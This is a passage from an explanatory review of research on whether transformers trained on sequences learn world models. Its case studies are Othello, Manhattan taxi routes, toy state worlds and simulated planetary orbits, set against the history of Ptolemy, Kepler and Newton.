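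The editing experiments also tested only which moves the network predicted as legal, so they couldn't show whether it uses discs that don't affect those moves. The linear probes could decode nearly all discs, at least until late in the game, but as the pendulum experiment showed, that doesn't mean the network uses all of them.

Random labels may also be a harsh test of a network that has the board in the form Nanda and colleagues found. If 64 parts of its activity stand for the 64 squares, two boards that differ in one disc will produce similar activity, and after a little retraining the network will tend to give them similar answers. That is reasonable for most questions about a board, but it lowers D-IB here because the labels of similar boards are unrelated. This similarity doesn't explain the imperfect R-IB, because any network that relies only on the board should give the same answer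 for two move lists that lead to the same board.

Vafa and colleagues also tried three tasks that were more natural, and pretraining helped on these. The transformer had to predict which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black had more discs along the edges.

| Task | Accuracy, random start | Accuracy, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
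| Top half or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edge squares | 96.7% | 99.6% |

All five designs improved on all three tasks. This is transfer, because legal moves alone don't determine which colour has more discs. However, a program that had the true board would make no mistakes.

Vafa and colleagues report that their inductive bias scores correlate with success on these tasks. For accuracy, they give correlations between 0.48 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating these from the published scores of all ten networks gives almost exactly the same sizes, but the signs are negative, so networks with a better ratio of R-IB to (1 − D-IB) tended to be less accurate. One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of the strongest correlation. The scores therefore don't show that doing well on the inductive bias probe helps a network with new tasks about the board.

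### From random games to language

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the basic result with larger networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model's first choice was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Starting from weights already trained on language usually didn't help, and often made the models slower to learn the game.

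When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. It isn't clear why, since a model that represented the board correctly should be able to update it with its own move and choose the next one almost as reliably.

Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, so they compared the models with one another. They found that a linear map could closely align one model's activity with another's, and they take this as more direct evidence that all of the models had learned the layout of the board. The alignment does show that the models learned similar things, but models that had all learned the same shortcuts would align too. The editing experiments therefore remain better evidence that the models learned the layout.

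Dubois cites Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration that language models build internal world models. It shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can build one, but ordinary text is a much less favourable case. The rules of Othello never change, the list of moves completely determines the board, and 20 million random games cover the possibilities far more evenly than people's writing covers the world.

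At the best layer of the network trained on human games, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4 per cent of the board's squares, compared with 1.7 per cent for the network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

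## Taxi routes in Manhattan: valid directions from an incoherent map

The test that the championship Othello network failed comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a 2024 paper mainly about taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, some of whom later devised the inductive bias probe, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan and asked whether the networks had recovered the street map. If transformers could recover maps this way, anyone with enough ride records could map a city without surveying it.

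The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the starting intersection, the destination, a list of compass directions such as north or southeast, and a marker for the end of the ride. It omits the intersections in between, just as an Othello record lists the moves but not the board positions.

The researchers made three sets of routes. The first contains 2.9 million shortest paths between places where taxis picked up and dropped off passengers in early 2014. The second contains 31 million shortest paths that they found after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks, which start at a random corner and take a random legal turn at every corner.

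All three networks did very well by the usual measures. They produced a valid route 96 to 99 per cent of the time between starts and destinations that were not paired in training. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path in 97 per cent of cases.

### Two routes to the same corner

Suppose two taxis heading for the same destination reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. The second can legally follow any directions from there that the first can. If a network accepts a continuation after one route but rejects it after the other, it has not treated the two routes as ending in the same place. When two routes end at different corners, at least one continuation must be legal after one route but not after the other.

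The Myhill–Nerode theorem defines states in this way, and causal states extend the idea to probabilities. Telling two corners apart may take long continuations, because they can allow the same next turn and differ only several blocks later.

Vafa and colleagues show that a program can score almost perfectly on a test of single moves without having recovered any of a game's rules. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes an illegal move only if it picks a full one. With 1,000 rows, the share of positions with no full column is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent, so the program looks nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a network has recovered all the rules if it is always right about which next moves are legal, but the Connect Four example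 shows that this conclusion does not follow if the network is only almost always right.

The compression test starts with two routes of equal length that lead to the same corner and have the same final destination. The network generates 30 continuations of the first route, using only directions to which it gives a probability above 1 per cent. The pair passes if the network also gives each of those directions a probability above 1 per cent when the continuations follow the second route. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

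The distinction test compares how the network continues routes that end at different corners or have different destinations. Precision is the share of differences between the network's continuations that match the true map. Recall is the share of differences on the true map that the network reproduces.

| Training routes | Top choice is a legal turn | Probe finds the corner | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
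|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The true map would score 1 in every column. The networks score about the same in the first two columns, but the network trained on random walks scores much higher than the others in the last three.

The random-walk network could score 0.50 for compression without confusing half the corners, because a single failure in any continuation fails the whole pair. If each continuation has 40 directions, 30 continuations contain 1,200, and a network that independently got one direction in 1,700 wrong would fail about half the time. The score also depends on the cut-off. When the researchers accepted any direction with a probability above 1 in 10,000, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression,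 1.00 for precision and 0.97 for recall. Neither of the other networks did well on all three measures at any cut-off they tried, so the negative conclusion about those two is much more secure.

The researchers also gave language models of the time clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. They then gave it pairs of clue sets that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether further statements could be true. In 79 per cent of pairs, its answers for the two sets differed on at least one statement.

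### Drawing the map

To see what was wrong, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's directions implied. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of corners and traced each route on the real map. Their algorithm drew real streets until it reached an impossible turn. It then added a false street in the direction the network gave, ending at whichever nearby corner let it follow the remaining directions furthest.

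Even the random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether a correct map with occasional errors would look just as bad, the researchers took routes from the true map, changed directions at random at the network's error rate, and redrew the map. The redrawn map was much closer to the true one.

This comparison rules out errors scattered at random, but the network could still represent the streets correctly and sometimes get the taxi's position wrong. It would then give directions suited to another corner, and the algorithm would have to draw a street from the taxi's real position to that corner, perhaps over several blocks.

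### Detours

The researchers next forced the networks off their chosen routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. The table gives the percentage of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
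| Shortest paths with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path training routes average nearly 40 turns, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly one route in three. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid. Even the random-walk network's success rate fell to 51 per cent when the researchers forced it, three-quarters of the time, to take the turn it rated least likely.

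Detours are a distribution shift for a network trained only on direct routes. Random walks are full of pointless turns, so a detour is nothing unusual for a network trained on them. The variety of the training routes seems to matter more than the size of the network or the amount of data. The random-walk network had far more data than the shortest-path network and about 17 times as many weights. But the network trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had ten times the data of the shortest-path network, and it did no better than the latter. The Othello results also suggest that variety matters. On the compression test, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

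### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. On new rides, the pattern closest to the network's current activity identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

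They then checked whether the network used these patterns. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the pattern for its corner, and added the pattern for another corner from which a different turn led to the same destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the right turn for the substituted corner. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8 per cent of the time when they used the patterns of random corners.

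The network also represents streets. The researchers inserted the pattern for a corner, supplied a direction, and looked for the pattern that grew most. For 77 per cent of the streets they tested, this was the pattern for the correct next corner, out of 4,516 candidates.

The drawn map looked so wrong because the network packs the patterns for thousands of corners into a few hundred dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true corner weakens, the pattern for another corner can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true corner. Corners with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of these confusions don't immediately lead to an illegal turn.

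Routes leave the streets mainly when a taxi has already made 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in the training data were of this kind, because random walks tend to double back. In rides like those used to draw the map, they made up 5.4 per cent of positions and accounted for 57 per cent of the routes that left the streets.

Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network's activity at the end of both routes identified the correct corner in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures arose later, as the continuations became unfamiliar to the network. Adding the correct corner's pattern after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under the harshest detours from 63 to 72 per cent. Many failures remained, so the network's losing track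 of its location is probably only part of the explanation, unless the added signal was too weak to prevent it.

"Incoherent map" therefore seems wrong for the random-walk network, though its directions are still unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. The description fits the other two networks better, because the same method reliably identified only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17 per cent in the one trained with traffic.

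Those two networks do represent the direction of the destination, and changing that representation steers the taxi. This may help explain how they find good routes without a good map. The random-walk network has a similar representation. When the researchers removed it, more than 99 per cent of turns stayed legal, but success in reaching destinations 18 or more moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

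### Predicting several turns ahead

All these networks learned by predicting one token at a time. In multi-token prediction, the network learns to predict several upcoming tokens from each point, although it still produces them one by one when in use. Two routes to the same corner can continue in the same ways, so training the network to predict further ahead ought to make it treat them alike.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried this on the shortest-path routes.

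| Training | Compression | Distinction precision | Valid routes, 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.692 |
| Next eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.716 |
| Next eight tokens, with matched activity | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.733 |

The standard errors are between 0.011 and 0.016, so the gains from plain multi-token prediction could be due to chance, but the loss of precision is too large to be explained by chance.

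Training a network to predict further ahead can raise the probability it gives to steps that no route contains. Suppose the only routes in the data are A → C → E and B → D → E. A network learning to predict two steps ahead from A has to raise the probability of E. Both C and D lead to E, so the training also strengthens the step from A to D, which is in neither route. On an artificial street map, training to predict four tokens raised the probability of such illegal shortcuts about sixfold, though it stayed near 0.01 per cent. To discourage them, Zhong and colleagues also trained the network to match its forecast of its own later activity to its actual activity after following the route ("matched activity" in the table).

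Results on random walks are better. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random-walk data for six passes, because they found that performance had not levelled off after the single pass used in the original study. With ordinary next-token training, the compression score was 0.65, and 85 per cent of routes were valid with a 75 per cent chance of random detours. The original figures were 0.50 and 74 per cent, so stopping early may explain some of the first network's weakness. Training to predict eight tokens ahead raised the share of valid routes under the same detours to 95 per cent, but compression was almost unchanged at 0.64.

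The paper's own method trains the network to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next token. It also reached 95 per cent with detours and raised compression to 0.71. Changing the objective can therefore help, but on this task no objective has helped as much as changing the routes.

### Hiding the steps in between

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, compared objectives in worlds small enough to work out by hand. One of these worlds has four states, numbered 0 to 3, which could be the four directions a camera can point. The action R turns the camera one place forward, so 0 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 0, and L turns it one place back. With two actions in each of four states, there are eight facts, such as "R takes 0 to 1".

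Suppose the training data omit the fact that R takes 1 to 2. A learner who has seen that L takes 2 to 1, and has noticed that L and R undo each other, can infer the missing fact. A network may or may not make this inference.

The researchers trained networks in two ways on the same paths. For example, one path starts at 3 and applies R twice, passing through 0 and ending at 1. In next-state training, the network is given "3, R, 0, R" and must output 1. It only needs the fact that R takes 0 to 1, so a table of the facts in the training data is enough for a perfect score, and the rule about L and R doesn't help. In what they call compositional training, the network is given "3, R, R" and must output 1, so it has to combine two moves without being given the result of the first.

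In the main experiments the worlds had 1,024 states, and the researchers withheld 5 per cent of the facts, all of which followed from the rest. They tested five kinds of rule, including these three:

- inverse: one action undoes another, as L undoes R
- commutative: the order of two actions makes no difference, as with a step forward and a step to the right
- composition: two actions together equal a third, as a parent's parent is a grandparent

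After next-state training, networks of every design had learned the facts they had seen but performed at chance on the withheld facts for all three. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference on the inverse rule. Average accuracy was 96 per cent when the intermediate states were hidden.

Both methods train a network to predict states, and they use identical paths, so the failure must depend on the information the network has when it predicts, not on prediction as such. This doesn't give an obvious remedy for the taxi networks, because their training sequences already leave out every corner between the start and the destination. The taxi networks also never have to output the corner they have reached, whereas compositional training requires a network to predict the state after each action.

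The difference also appeared in a less artificial setting, a simulated house in which networks predicted what an agent would see after a step. Networks shown the intermediate views were about 50 per cent accurate on withheld steps, little better than the 41 to 44 per cent achieved by shifting the picture. Networks not shown those views reached 83 per cent for inverse rules and 93 per cent for commutative ones.

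The researchers trained some language models on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" and others on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". They then asked about grandparents that no training sentence had named as such. Models trained on the second kind of sentence were right 73 per cent of the time, while those trained on the first kind were right about 1 per cent of the time on the rules tested. But the second kind of sentence nearly states the answer. When Detkov and Thomson removed the corresponding paths from an artificial world, accuracy in that world fell from 92 to 50 per cent.

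Even with compositional training, networks become less accurate as a missing fact takes more steps to infer. Suppose that F and R lead to the same place in either order, and that the data show F taking 1 to 0, R taking 0 to 2, and R taking 1 to 3. Going from 1 by F and then R leads to 2, so going by R and then F must lead there too, which means that F takes 3 to 2. Working that out takes one step of inference, and a missing fact that can't be worked out without it takes two. Networks trained on paths of two actions got 95 per cent of one-step facts right, 49 per cent of two-step facts and 15 per cent of three-step facts. Training on paths of four actions raised the two-step figure to 95 per cent, but accuracy on the facts that needed the most steps levelled off at about 20 per cent.

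Both methods failed on some rules. In the four-state world, four turns to the left bring the camera back to where it started, so if L takes 0 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, it must take 1 to 0. The networks stayed at chance on rules of this kind, for cycles of three, four and five steps, even when the training paths were long enough to complete the cycle.

Relations that branch were also a problem. If Ines is Dana's parent, then Dana is Ines's child, but Ines may have other children, so following "child" from Ines may not lead back to Dana. In artificial families where every parent had one child, compositional training recovered 99 per cent of the missing facts. It recovered 63 per cent when each parent had a 10 per cent chance of a second child, and at most 3 per cent when that chance was 75 per cent or more. In the real family records used for the language models, parents had 2.5 children on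 average, and the models did not learn to reverse the relation from either way of writing the sentences.

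## Planetary orbits: Ptolemy, Kepler, Newton and a transformer

For about fifteen centuries, astronomers predicted where the planets would appear without knowing what moved them. They had only the positions of lights in the sky, whereas researchers could check the taxi networks against the true map of Manhattan. Researchers have recently repeated part of this history with neural networks, using simulated planets whose laws of motion they know.

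### Circles on circles

Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it stops and moves backwards for some weeks before drifting eastwards again. Ptolemy, an astronomer in second-century Alexandria, reproduced this motion with two circles. The planet travels round the smaller circle, called the epicycle, while the epicycle's centre travels round a larger circle with the Earth near its centre.

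The method works because both planets go round the sun. The Earth is one astronomical unit (AU) from the sun, while Mars is 1.52 AU from it and takes 1.88 years to go round. If both orbits were circles, the Earth would cover 6.28 AU a year and Mars 5.08. When the Earth overtakes Mars, the two are 0.52 AU apart and Mars falls behind at 1.2 AU a year, so it appears to move backwards by about a third of a degree a day.

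An observer on Earth therefore sees Mars's circular motion minus the Earth's, and subtracting one circular motion from another gives the same kind of path as adding them. Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars is really the Earth's orbit, which is why its motion is synchronized with the sun's. Although Ptolemy thought the Earth stood still, a modern reader can work out the relative sizes of the two orbits from his figures.

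With more circles, the same method can approximate almost any path that repeats:

*x* = Σ *r*ₖ cos(*ω*ₖ*t* + *φ*ₖ), *y* = Σ *r*ₖ sin(*ω*ₖ*t* + *φ*ₖ).

Each circle *k* has its own radius *r*, speed *ω* and starting angle *φ*. Mathematicians call the sum of these circular motions a Fourier series. Suppose a planet moved around a square at constant speed. Two circles would give its position to within about a tenth of the distance from the square's centre to a corner. The second circle would be a ninth the size of the first and turn three times as fast in the opposite direction. Adding more circles could make the error as small as required. A good fit with many circles is therefore poor evidence that anything in the sky moves in circles.

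In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, the historian of astronomy Gingerich (1975) recomputed the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables, which astronomers used to make their predictions. He found that the tables used Ptolemy's original scheme, with a single epicycle for each outer planet. His results closely matched the predictions that a leading astronomer published in the early sixteenth century. Popular histories often say that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system grew so complex that it failed, and one edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica gave each planet forty to sixty. Gingerich calls this a myth.

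By Gingerich's count, Ptolemy needed 15 circles to predict how the sun, moon and planets move along the zodiac. Nicolaus Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre in 1543, needed 18. So Ptolemy's predictions didn't succeed merely because he kept adding circles.

### Saving the phenomena

The predictions were good enough to find a planet in the sky, but not precise. Gingerich compared sixteenth-century predictions with modern calculations of where the planets were. The errors for Mars sometimes reached 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full moon, and were about as large after Copernicus as before.

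Tycho Brahe, the best observer before the telescope, compared both systems' predictions with the sky for almost forty years. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the results from his notebooks. The table gives a few of the errors in degrees, with a plus sign where the prediction was ahead of the true position.

| Body and date | Error of Ptolemaic prediction | Error of Copernican prediction |
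|---|---|---|
| Mars, 10 August 1593 | +5.3 | −4.1 |
| Mars, 6 June 1591 | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| Mars, 25 October 1595 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Jupiter, 12 June 1591 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| Venus, 26 April 1589 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Sun, 9 March 1586 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

Putting the sun in the right place did not reliably improve the predictions. Much of the error came from the numbers astronomers used for the sizes, speeds and positions of the circles. With the best possible numbers, Ptolemy's arrangement could have predicted Mars's position to within about a degree.

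Copernicus's book appeared with an anonymous preface by the theologian Andreas Osiander, who hoped to head off criticism. He wrote that nobody could know what truly happens in the heavens, so an astronomer may "construct whatever causes or hypotheses he pleases" as long as they give the right positions. This was the old view that astronomy need only "save the phenomena", or reproduce what observers see. On that view, Ptolemy and Copernicus had merely offered two ways to calculate, and Tycho's records gave no strong reason to prefer either. Breiman later used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases like this, where different models fit the same data about equally well.

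Copernicus wanted more than a way to calculate planetary positions. Observers could see a planet's direction but not its distance, so doubling both of Ptolemy's circles for Mars would leave the predictions unchanged. Nothing in Ptolemy's system tied the size of one planet's circles to another's. Copernicus's system replaces a separate circle for each planet with the Earth's orbit, which fixes all the planets' distances relative to one another. He compared the older arrangement to a monster made from the hands, feet and head of different bodies. Gingerich concludes that this sense of order, rather than new observations, led Copernicus to his system. In 1543, accuracy alone gave astronomers little reason to prefer it to Ptolemy's.

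A different kind of observation did distinguish them. In Ptolemy's system as astronomers usually drew it, Venus always stays between the Earth and the sun, so it should never look nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that it goes through all the phases, as the moon does. The two systems could agree about the direction of Venus and disagree about how much of its lit side faces us. (Tycho had a compromise of his own, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the Earth, and it passed this test too.)

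### What Newton added to Kepler

Johannes Kepler used Tycho's observations to replace the circles with ellipses, and his tables of 1627 reduced the errors from degrees to minutes of arc. Under his laws, each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The ratio *a*³/*T*² is the same for every planet, where *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *T* is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit.

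Isaac Newton derived these laws from a force. Two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with a force

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant, and a force accelerates a body in proportion to *F* divided by the body's mass. For a single planet going round the sun, this gives Kepler's ellipse again. Keyon Vafa, who led the taxi and Othello studies, told MIT that both men's models worked essentially the same way on that task, and that Newton's ideas also worked on new ones. The same formulas cover cannonballs, tides and satellites.

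The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are. Things near the ground fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. Dividing that by 60² gives 0.0027, the acceleration that keeps the moon in its orbit. Kepler's ellipses describe the moon's path fairly well but don't describe how an apple falls.

Newton's law can also weigh a planet. If *a* is in AU and *T* is in years, *a*³/*T*² gives the mass of the central body as a multiple of the sun's. Jupiter's moon Callisto orbits at 0.0126 AU and takes 0.0457 years, so Jupiter has

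0.0126³ / 0.0457² ≈ 0.00096

of the sun's mass, or roughly a thousandth. Kepler's law holds for Jupiter's moons as well, with a different constant, but only Newton's theory identifies that constant with a mass.

The calculation gives no information about Callisto's own mass, because that mass cancels out. A moon twice as heavy would feel twice the gravitational force, but it would also need twice the force to accelerate at the same rate.

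### A transformer trained on orbits

In the paper that introduced the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Then they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next one.

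The transformer predicted orbits in held-out solar systems very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999. When it generated 100 steps by itself, its mean squared error was still about a thousand times smaller than the error from predicting that no planet would move.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's predictions at the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers.

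They ran the search on five samples of the network's answers and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The expression cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, but the true force varies more than a billionfold across the simulated systems.

Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples were drawn at random from the answers of a single fine-tuned network, which computes one function. It seems more likely that the network's errors follow no simple formula and that the search fitted different chance patterns each time. The result is still evidence against the network having learned Newton's law. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar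 known cases, the same search recovered the correct law from that method's answers in all five samples.

### Could the network have known the force?

The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, which is small. As with Callisto, a planet's own mass then has almost no effect on its path. A planet with Jupiter's mass and one with the Earth's would follow nearly the same orbit if they started at the same position and velocity, but the force on the heavier one would be 318 times as large. Even a predictor with a correct model of gravity could not calculate the size of that force from the planet's positions.

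Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. A planet's mass stays the same along its orbit, so one known force fixes all the others. If the force is 4 units at a distance of 1 AU, it must be 1 unit at 2 AU. This makes the task possible but still hard, because the network would have to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 test systems in its weights after seeing two examples of each. The method that recovered Newton's law received the masses directly, so its success shows that the formula search works, but not that the network had the information it needed.

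In another control, they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies circle a common balance point, and a body three times as far from that point as its partner has a third of its partner's mass, so the positions do reveal the masses. The search now gave *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which correctly rises with mass and falls with distance but is still wrong.

This control has its own problem, because the bodies had at most a hundredth of the sun's mass and such light bodies orbit each other slowly. If the distances were the same as in the main experiment, a typical pair 20 AU apart would take about 900 years to complete an orbit. A thousand weekly observations cover less than twenty years, so the observed paths would hardly curve.

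The test on our own solar system is the most convincing because the planets' masses didn't matter. The researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1. To get Mars right, the network only had to predict a force that always pointed at the sun and weakened from 1 at the closest approach to 0.69 at the farthest point. It failed even when given some of the correct forces as examples.

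Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the forces at ten of them, described only as "outcomes", and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. In the published example, multiplying two of the known outcomes by the squared distance gives 0.02118 and 0.02119, which fits an inverse-square law. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, but they did not identify it here. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

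### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the transformer's design to find the cause of the failure. They started with the 7,000 bins. Each bin is represented at the start of training by a random list of numbers, so nothing in the network yet indicates that bin 3,500 is closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn the layout of space from the data.

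In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The bins were too fine for the amount of data. In small experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share 2.5 times as large, and making up for it takes about 2.2 times as much data.

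Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" for a world model, because computing a force requires distances. That seems too strong here. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, which seems hard to do without representing which bins are neighbours. It may have stored the layout in a form that a linear probe can't read, or computed it in later layers.

They then stopped using bins and trained networks directly on coordinates. When a network continued from its own predictions, small errors built up and often sent the planet's predicted path into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted better than the best networks that used bins, whatever the size of the training set.

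The better networks still did not compute forces precisely. That changed only when Liu and colleagues let the network see just the present position and the one before it. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough if the time step is short:

next ≈ 2 × present − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where *G* times the sun's mass is 1, and the time step is 0.2. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). Repeating that step in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity adds an acceleration of 1 towards the sun, which moves the forecast inwards by 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that is given only two positions must account for the acceleration somehow, whereas one that is given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and extend it.

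Linear probes suggest that the networks did roughly this. The ellipse probes tested for the lengths of the two axes and a vector that gives which way the ellipse is elongated and by how much.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | more accurate |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | less accurate |

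Between these extremes, the ellipse gradually became easier to read and the force harder to read as the network was given more of the past.

The last column is the most relevant to what accuracy can show. Engineers normally pick the network with the best long-range predictions, which here would have been the one that encoded the force less well. Shmueli's false model could predict better than the true one because it had fewer weights to estimate. In this case, the better predictor also describes the orbit correctly, because a lone planet's path really is an ellipse.

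This seems to happen because two positions give a poor estimate of a planet's speed. If each position is wrong by about 0.001, the speed, which is the difference between them divided by 0.2, may be wrong by about 0.007. On the circular orbit above, that changes the predicted period by about 2 per cent, and after one revolution the planet is about 0.13 from where it should be. When a network fits a single ellipse to a hundred positions, their errors largely cancel out. The long-range result is therefore a reason to use more observations, not to prefer ellipses to forces. Newtonian astronomers also estimate a planet's speed from many observations before they apply the law.

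The force result has limits too. All of the simulated suns had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. If their masses had differed, as they did in the data of Vafa and colleagues, working out how strongly a particular sun pulls would have taken at least three positions, because two can't show how much the path bends. Liu and colleagues also showed that the force could be decoded from the network but didn't test whether the network used it.

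### Building in the laws of motion

An earlier network did lead researchers to Newton's law of gravitation, but they had built in much of the physics. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used NASA's records of the positions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, every half hour from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first thirty years and kept the last three for testing.

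Their network computes an interaction for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. By design, the effects on the two bodies are equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The network then adds up the interactions on each body and divides the total by a number learned for that body, which plays the role of mass in Newton's second law. The researchers also rotated the solar system at random during training, so that no direction in space would be special. Apart from the masses, the network only had to learn how the interaction depends on distance and on the two masses.

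Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to this one part of the network. Newton's formula had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than a hundred million candidates. The masses the network learned were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers replaced the learned interaction with Newton's formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent.

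The formula also predicted better than the network it came from. The network's orbits began to drift after several months, while the formula with the refitted masses did as well over the three test years as Newton's law with the true masses. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, that the network closer to Newton predicted worse. The formula had very few numbers left to fit, and Lemos and colleagues could estimate those from thirty years of data. They point out that the formula should also work for a galaxy, while the network is accurate only for inputs like those it was trained on.

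The largest errors in the masses were for bodies that hardly pull on anything else in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid. Even a network with Newton's laws of motion built in can't infer the mass of a planet that has no visible effect on its neighbours. This matters for the experiment by Vafa and colleagues because no planet in their main simulations had such an effect.

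Lemos and colleagues say that their method needed this prior knowledge. Their result is good evidence that the orbits contain enough information for a learner that already has the laws of motion to identify the law of gravitation, but it is not evidence that a network trained only to predict would find the laws of motion or the law of gravitation.

### No model, or a different model

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that science needs explanations as well as predictions. They call the orbit experiment the starkest example of the gap between the two, and interpret it as showing that networks fail to learn Newtonian mechanics even when they predict orbits accurately.

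That reading leaves open what the network learned instead. It may have no model of the solar system beyond a collection of local rules, as Vafa and colleagues suggest, or it may have a good model that isn't Newton's. Liu and colleagues' results make the second possibility more plausible, since their own transformer encoded ellipses when its input covered a long stretch of the past.

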